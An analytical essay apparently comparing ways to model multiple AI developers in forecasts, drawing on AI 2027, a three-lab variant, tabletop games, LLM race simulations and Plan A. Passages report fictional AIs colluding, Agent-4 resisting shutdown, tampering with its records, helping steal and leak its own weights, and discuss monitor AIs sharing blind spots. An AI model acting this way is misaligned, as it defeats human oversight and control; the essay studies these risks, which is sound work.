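Having several strong AIs protects people only if the AIs don't join forces. In AI 2027, they join forces in both endings, but Gatlen doubts they could do it so easily.

DeepCent-2, the weaker AI, would struggle to check whether Agent-5 was cheating while the two AIs designed their successor. They would also have to combine two sets of values spread through two enormous networks. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. During that time, people might become suspicious or someone might build a better AI.

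He suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose that a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in charge and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in charge. If they agreed to delete one at random, with an 80% chance of Agent-5 surviving and a 20% chance of its rival surviving, each would double its chance of winning. But the loser would have to accept deletion, and no stronger power exists to enforce the agreement.

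AI 2027 proposes enforcing a deal gradually. Both countries replace their chips, a few at a time, with chips that can run only an AI bound by the treaty. If one country breaks the agreement when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the treaty's AI on 30% of its own chips as well as all the chips on the other side. The longer the replacement goes on, the less a country can gain by cheating.

This answers some of Gatlen's doubts. The AIs don't have to combine their values if the new AI's only job is to enforce a treaty that divides resources between them, as it does in the slowdown ending. Lack of time is also less of an obstacle in the race ending, where the deal comes in 2029 and Agent-5's copies do about a century of thinking in six months.

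The weaker AI would still have difficulty knowing whether the stronger one has hidden a flaw in the design. AI 2027's slowdown ending describes a similar problem between the governments. American diplomats offer tests that would reveal DeepCent-2's true goals, but China can't tell whether DeepCent-2 has sabotaged the results. The scenario assumes that the AIs can check each other's work a month later, even though their governments could not.

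With more AIs, a conspiracy among them should be harder to keep secret, because any of them could gain people's trust by exposing the others. But an AI that fears being shut down by its developer would also have more possible allies.

### The same year with three close American labs

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a closer race than AI 2027 does. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent begins more than six months behind. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates, and its only other major change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

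Competition helps at first. Elaris values its reputation for reliability, so for several months it avoids a faster way of reasoning that would make its AI's thoughts unreadable. After a whistleblower reveals the doubts about Agent-4 in October, the President can order Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. The human experts find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, but the President still has Agent-4 shut down.

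By then Agent-4 has an ally abroad. Because it expected OpenBrain to turn against it, it helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself without being noticed. At DeepCent, that copy joins with the Chinese AI, Deep-1, in what the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Agent-4 improves Deep-1's methods, and Deep-1 later encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American test results. In this story, having more labs doesn't prevent AIs from colluding across borders.

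The American industry doesn't stay divided for long either. NeuroMorph merges with Elaris in October, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose AI seems more trustworthy. The United States again has one dominant developer, but it is now Elaris instead of OpenBrain, which led in January. A prediction that OpenBrain's owners would win would have been wrong within a year.

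The scenario also assumes slightly easier alignment, more persuasive AIs and a more competent government, so the number of labs can't account for every difference from AI 2027. The shutdown and the mutual tests depend on the government's behavior as well as on having a second lab.

On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the files needed to run it, across the internet. It then offers to help leaders in several dozen countries that fear American dominance. Any government with enough chips can now have a very powerful AI, but they would all be running copies of Agent-4, with the same hidden goals.

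## Methods that keep several developers apart

When the AI Futures Project gave OpenBrain two close American competitors, the story ended differently, but the same writers still decided what all three companies would do. Writers who have just invented one company's secret plan cannot easily ignore it when they write its rivals' decisions. A tabletop exercise avoids this problem by having a different person play each company.

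### Tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project keeps the labs separate in its own exercises, even though *AI 2027* follows only OpenBrain. A game that Contrary Research wrote for a retreat uses the name OpenBrain for a leading lab modelled on OpenAI, and gives another player a safety-focused rival modelled on Anthropic. The rival is behind but has the government's trust. OpenBrain's player has to keep the company at the frontier, sell products, avoid nationalisation and avoid building anything the company can't control. The game's designers chose these goals, so the game can show how companies with such goals might clash, but not whether real companies have them.

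The game Intelligence Rising also gives AI companies separate teams. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about how AI will develop, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game usually has four teams and takes four to five hours. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, or companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. With more players, the organisers can add Google or another company.

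The game's developers have learned from it that players who think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, a concern they say has been growing. They have also learned that AI causes problems, including misinformation and bias, well before it becomes very powerful, and that the technology can develop in very different ways.

The military attacks show why separate players are useful. A team attacks because it fears what will happen if another team wins, and nobody has that fear in a forecast with only one developer. *AI 2027* does have China consider an attack, but its authors had to think of that themselves, whereas a player in a game may do something that none of the organisers expected.

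Games are much less useful for estimating how often such things would happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. If a team had launched an attack in 10 of those games (an invented number), the rate would be 23%, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval would run from 13% to 38%. An event that never happened in 43 games could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

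More games would narrow these intervals, but they would still only measure how often attacks happen in the game. That frequency depends on how the rules reward an attack and on what the person running the game decides it achieves. The players also know that nobody will die. Intelligence Rising has had five versions for different audiences, so the 43 games probably did not all follow the same rules.

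The choice of players also matters. People who volunteer for a game about an AI race are probably more worried about AI, or more excited by it, than most executives and officials. *AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 whose organisers instead selected 19 leaders of the animal movement for their possible influence on that movement. The leaders played governments, frontier AI labs and meat companies, among others, and great-power conflict and food shortages repeatedly overrode their efforts for animals. Campaigners can learn from this exercise, but it is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, because campaigners played those companies.

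### Races between language models

A computer can simulate a race hundreds of times. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play two to five companies in a simple race. In each round, every company secretly chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

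When there are two companies, each earns 1 in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that tie split it. But a winner can then lose everything it has earned, with probability

p × (number of its Unsafe rounds / number of rounds)

where p is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and runs no such risk.

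In a race of exactly nine rounds, a company can expect to earn:

| Company's choices | Rival's choices | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Copies the company's last move | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
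| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe round wins the prize from a rival that never reacts, and is well worth the risk even when p is 90%. If the rival copies the move in the next round, the two companies tie, and at the two higher risks the first company would have done better to stay Safe. It could still win by choosing Unsafe in the last round, but nobody knows in advance which round that is. Whether cutting corners is worthwhile therefore depends on how the rival responds, and a composite developer has no rival.

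Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, and collected 685 answers to questions about it. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%.

The wording also affected the results. Pham and colleagues set the same game in different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed Qwen's behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

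They ran this audit only on Qwen, which was not one of the seven models they compared with people. Some of those seven are much stronger and may follow the game better, but the audit doesn't establish that.

The human data came from 340 players in an earlier two-company experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

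GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it chose its moves differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice, and people were more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. The opponent's last move hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Pham and colleagues also sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, whereas Claude Opus 5 used only two. A forecaster who has copies of one model play every company may therefore get companies that all behave alike.

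In the races with three or more companies, adding competitors had no single effect:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

These results are weak evidence against the mathematical models in which more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Each percentage rests on only 30 races, and the rewards change with the number of companies. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 0.33 a round in a three-company race, earns nothing in a four-company race, and loses 0.2 a round in a five-company race. Pham and colleagues did not run a matching race with two companies, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of the number of companies.

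Instructions had a much larger effect than the number of companies. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues described each company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could make the simulated industry careful or reckless by changing a sentence in the prompt. The game also leaves out regulation, communication between companies and harm to anyone except the winner, so researchers can't use it to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone.

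### Sets of scenarios

Scenario writers can include laws, investors and wars, and can vary the number of developers by writing several stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five main scenarios, some with more than one ending, that differ in how many developers lead. In "Plateau", progress stalls, and smaller, cheaper models run locally and suit particular languages and communities. In "Silicon Blackmail", one of the endings of the "Big AI" scenario, a few private companies come to dominate development. After DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open-weight models, CFG also revised an ending of its "Takeoff" scenario to spread developers across more countries.

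These scenarios do not isolate the effect of more developers, because CFG also changed other things. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau", threefold in "Big AI" and 3.5-fold in "Takeoff". If one story ends better than another, the number of companies or the speed of progress could be the reason. The AI Futures Project's 2027 story with three close American labs came closer to a fair test, though the number of labs was not the only change.

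CFG's yes-or-no question about a clear front-runner is also too coarse for this dispute. Its threshold is a one-year lead, so it puts OpenBrain's lead and the real leaders' two-month lead in the same class, although the two leads have very different consequences for a company that wants to pause.

CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility, not only the most likely. That is reasonable for planning, but readers who want to know, for example, how likely one company is to dominate would have to supply the probabilities themselves.

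The set is not fully independent of *AI 2027* either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 outside experts CFG consulted, and CFG generally treated Dean's projection for the best-resourced American company as an upper limit on its training runs. Agreement between the two projects about compute is therefore weak confirmation of either. The work is also slow. CFG took about eight months, during which DeepSeek's progress forced it to revise what it had written.

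### Scenarios that name real companies

Writers can also keep developers apart by using real companies. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* (2025) follows AI companies under their own names. Readers can grade a scenario like this without first deciding which company OpenBrain represents. The writer can draw on facts about each company that a composite wouldn't have, such as Google's advertising income.

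But a scenario that names real companies goes out of date sooner than one with a composite developer. A forecast that OpenAI would stay in front throughout 2025 would have been wrong by November, when Google overtook it, while a forecast only about what "the leader" would do would have needed no changes.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), made more use of real companies. Subtitled "Plan A", it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies train the AIs, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI as examples. Real names are probably easier to use in a story where companies follow the rules than in one like *AI 2027*, where the leading company's AI betrays everyone.

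### Why AI 2040 needs more than one developer

Under Plan A, both countries put almost all AI chips in data centres that the other side can inspect. They set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, with AIs about as able as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

Kokotajlo explains the plan's principles in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). One is that several companies in several countries should reach comparable capabilities, because he thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives or one president controlled all the most capable AIs. Two of the other principles are a ban on rapid intelligence explosions and the publication of all frontier research. He expects these to make capabilities comparable, because the other companies will catch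 up if nobody can race ahead or keep secrets.

A forecaster could not test this plan with a single composite, because several of its safeguards require more than one developer. Customers and voters can reject an AI with hidden political biases only if a comparable one is available. More importantly, the plan uses AIs from other companies and countries to watch each AI and report anything suspicious to people.

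For example, suppose three AIs from other companies watch a fourth, and each has a 20% chance of missing an act of sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than using one of them.

Plan A may make shared blind spots more likely. The publication that lets other companies catch up also lets them copy the leader's training methods, and AIs trained in the same way may fail in the same way. Outside researchers could use the published methods to look for such flaws, which might more than offset the added risk. But to judge how much protection it had, a government would need to know both how many companies there were and how differently they had trained their AIs.

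Plan A may also underestimate how hard it would be to keep the companies separate. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Plan A doesn't consider a government takeover of the companies, although the Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations could provide the legal authority. The commenter doubted that a government that thought superintelligence was near would leave it to private companies. If the American government merged its companies, only foreign AIs could watch the American ones from outside.

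Another dispute is about spillovers. A commenter on the forum version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that publishing research mainly speeds up research. Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made the later success of OpenAI and Anthropic possible. The commenter therefore wanted governments to restrict what researchers tell one another. One reply objected that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, and another pointed out that Plan A also slows work on algorithms directly.

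Both sides could be right, because publication can help followers catch up with the leader and can also help everyone move forward. A model with a single frontier includes only the second effect, so it would represent publication as pure acceleration and leave out how publication removes a reason to race.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Both figures are judgements rather than model results. *Additional research for Plan A* invites other writers to vary its assumptions, and it would be useful to try a version in which a government merges the companies halfway through.

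### Adding rivals to a single composite

A forecaster who has no time for any of these methods can keep one composite developer and describe its rivals with a distribution for the lead, a spillover rate and a rule for how they respond.

To model the lead, a forecaster can start with the seven leads on Epoch AI's index from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. A lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and allows for a few very long leads, fits them with a median of 56 days and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Under it, 80% of leads last between one and 3.5 months, and about one in six lasts longer than three months, the low end of the range in *AI 2027*. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the seven leads overlap, six belong to OpenAI, and all concern public models.

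The spillover rate, s, is the share of the leader's results that a follower can copy instead of discovering. If the leader works at speed vA and the follower at speed vB when each is at the same stage, the lead stays constant when

s = 1 − vB / vA

The lead shrinks as the spillover rate rises. Dean expected OpenAI to have 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and Google 16%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, Google would do research 89% as fast as OpenAI and could keep pace by copying 11% of OpenAI's results. Anthropic, with 11% of the world's compute, would have to copy 26%.

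The response rule matters most when the leader slows down. Suppose it has a lead of L months and pauses for P months, while its rivals continue at a fraction r of their usual speed. The rivals make rP months of progress. If that is less than L, they are still behind when the leader starts again, and the frontier has lost the full P months. If it is more, they have overtaken the leader and moved the frontier forward by rP − L months. The delay to the frontier is therefore the smaller of

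P and L + (1 − r)P

For a six-month pause, this gives:

| Rivals' speed during the pause | Delay with a two-month lead | Delay with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2 months | 6 months |
| 84% | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 5 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | 6 months |

A composite with no rivals gives six months in every case. That would be right if OpenBrain were six months ahead of everyone, but the real leaders are about two months ahead. The 84% comes from Gan's race, in which two labs cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute when the third almost stops. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's third lab restrains itself for the whole takeoff, not just six months.

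Forecasters can use other methods to find better response rules. Tabletop exercises suggest that a rival might attack. The human players in the two-company race tended to copy their opponent's last move, which would make r lower when the leader slows down. Rivals might also slow down without choosing to. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because most Chinese progress builds on American progress. A spillover rate and a response rule would then partly include the same effect, which a forecaster has to avoid counting twice.

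This middle course adds only a few parameters to the model, but nobody has measured most of them well. A forecaster should try several values and report whether the forecast changes. The method also treats the rivals as a group whose behavior is fixed, so it is unreliable for predicting the effects of policies that would change that behavior.

### The simplest method for each question

A forecast of when an AI capability first arrives needs only a small correction for rival developers. An AI takeover, however, can depend on choices that aren't captured by the size of the leader's lead or the rate at which its advances spread to rivals. A rival's AI may expose a takeover plot or join it, and a government may merge the companies before the plot succeeds, so a forecaster has to represent these actors separately. Games and scenarios can supply possible routes to a takeover, but people still have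 to judge the probability of each step.

| Question | Simplest adequate method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| When will the first developer automate AI research? | One composite with the leader's resources, and a distribution for the lead to allow for a rival arriving first | Which company it will be |
| How much would a pause delay AI if it bound every developer? | One composite | Whether the developers would obey |
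| How much would a pause by one company delay AI? | One composite with a lead, a spillover rate and a response rule | How fast rivals would really go |
| Would rivals join a voluntary pause? | A multi-actor model, with tabletop exercises to suggest moves it has left out | What the companies want and what they can see of one another |
| How might someone use AI to take over? | Tabletop exercises or a set of scenarios | How likely each route is |
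| How likely is a takeover? | A multi-actor model with separate developers, AIs and governments, and a judged probability for each step | Almost every probability in it |
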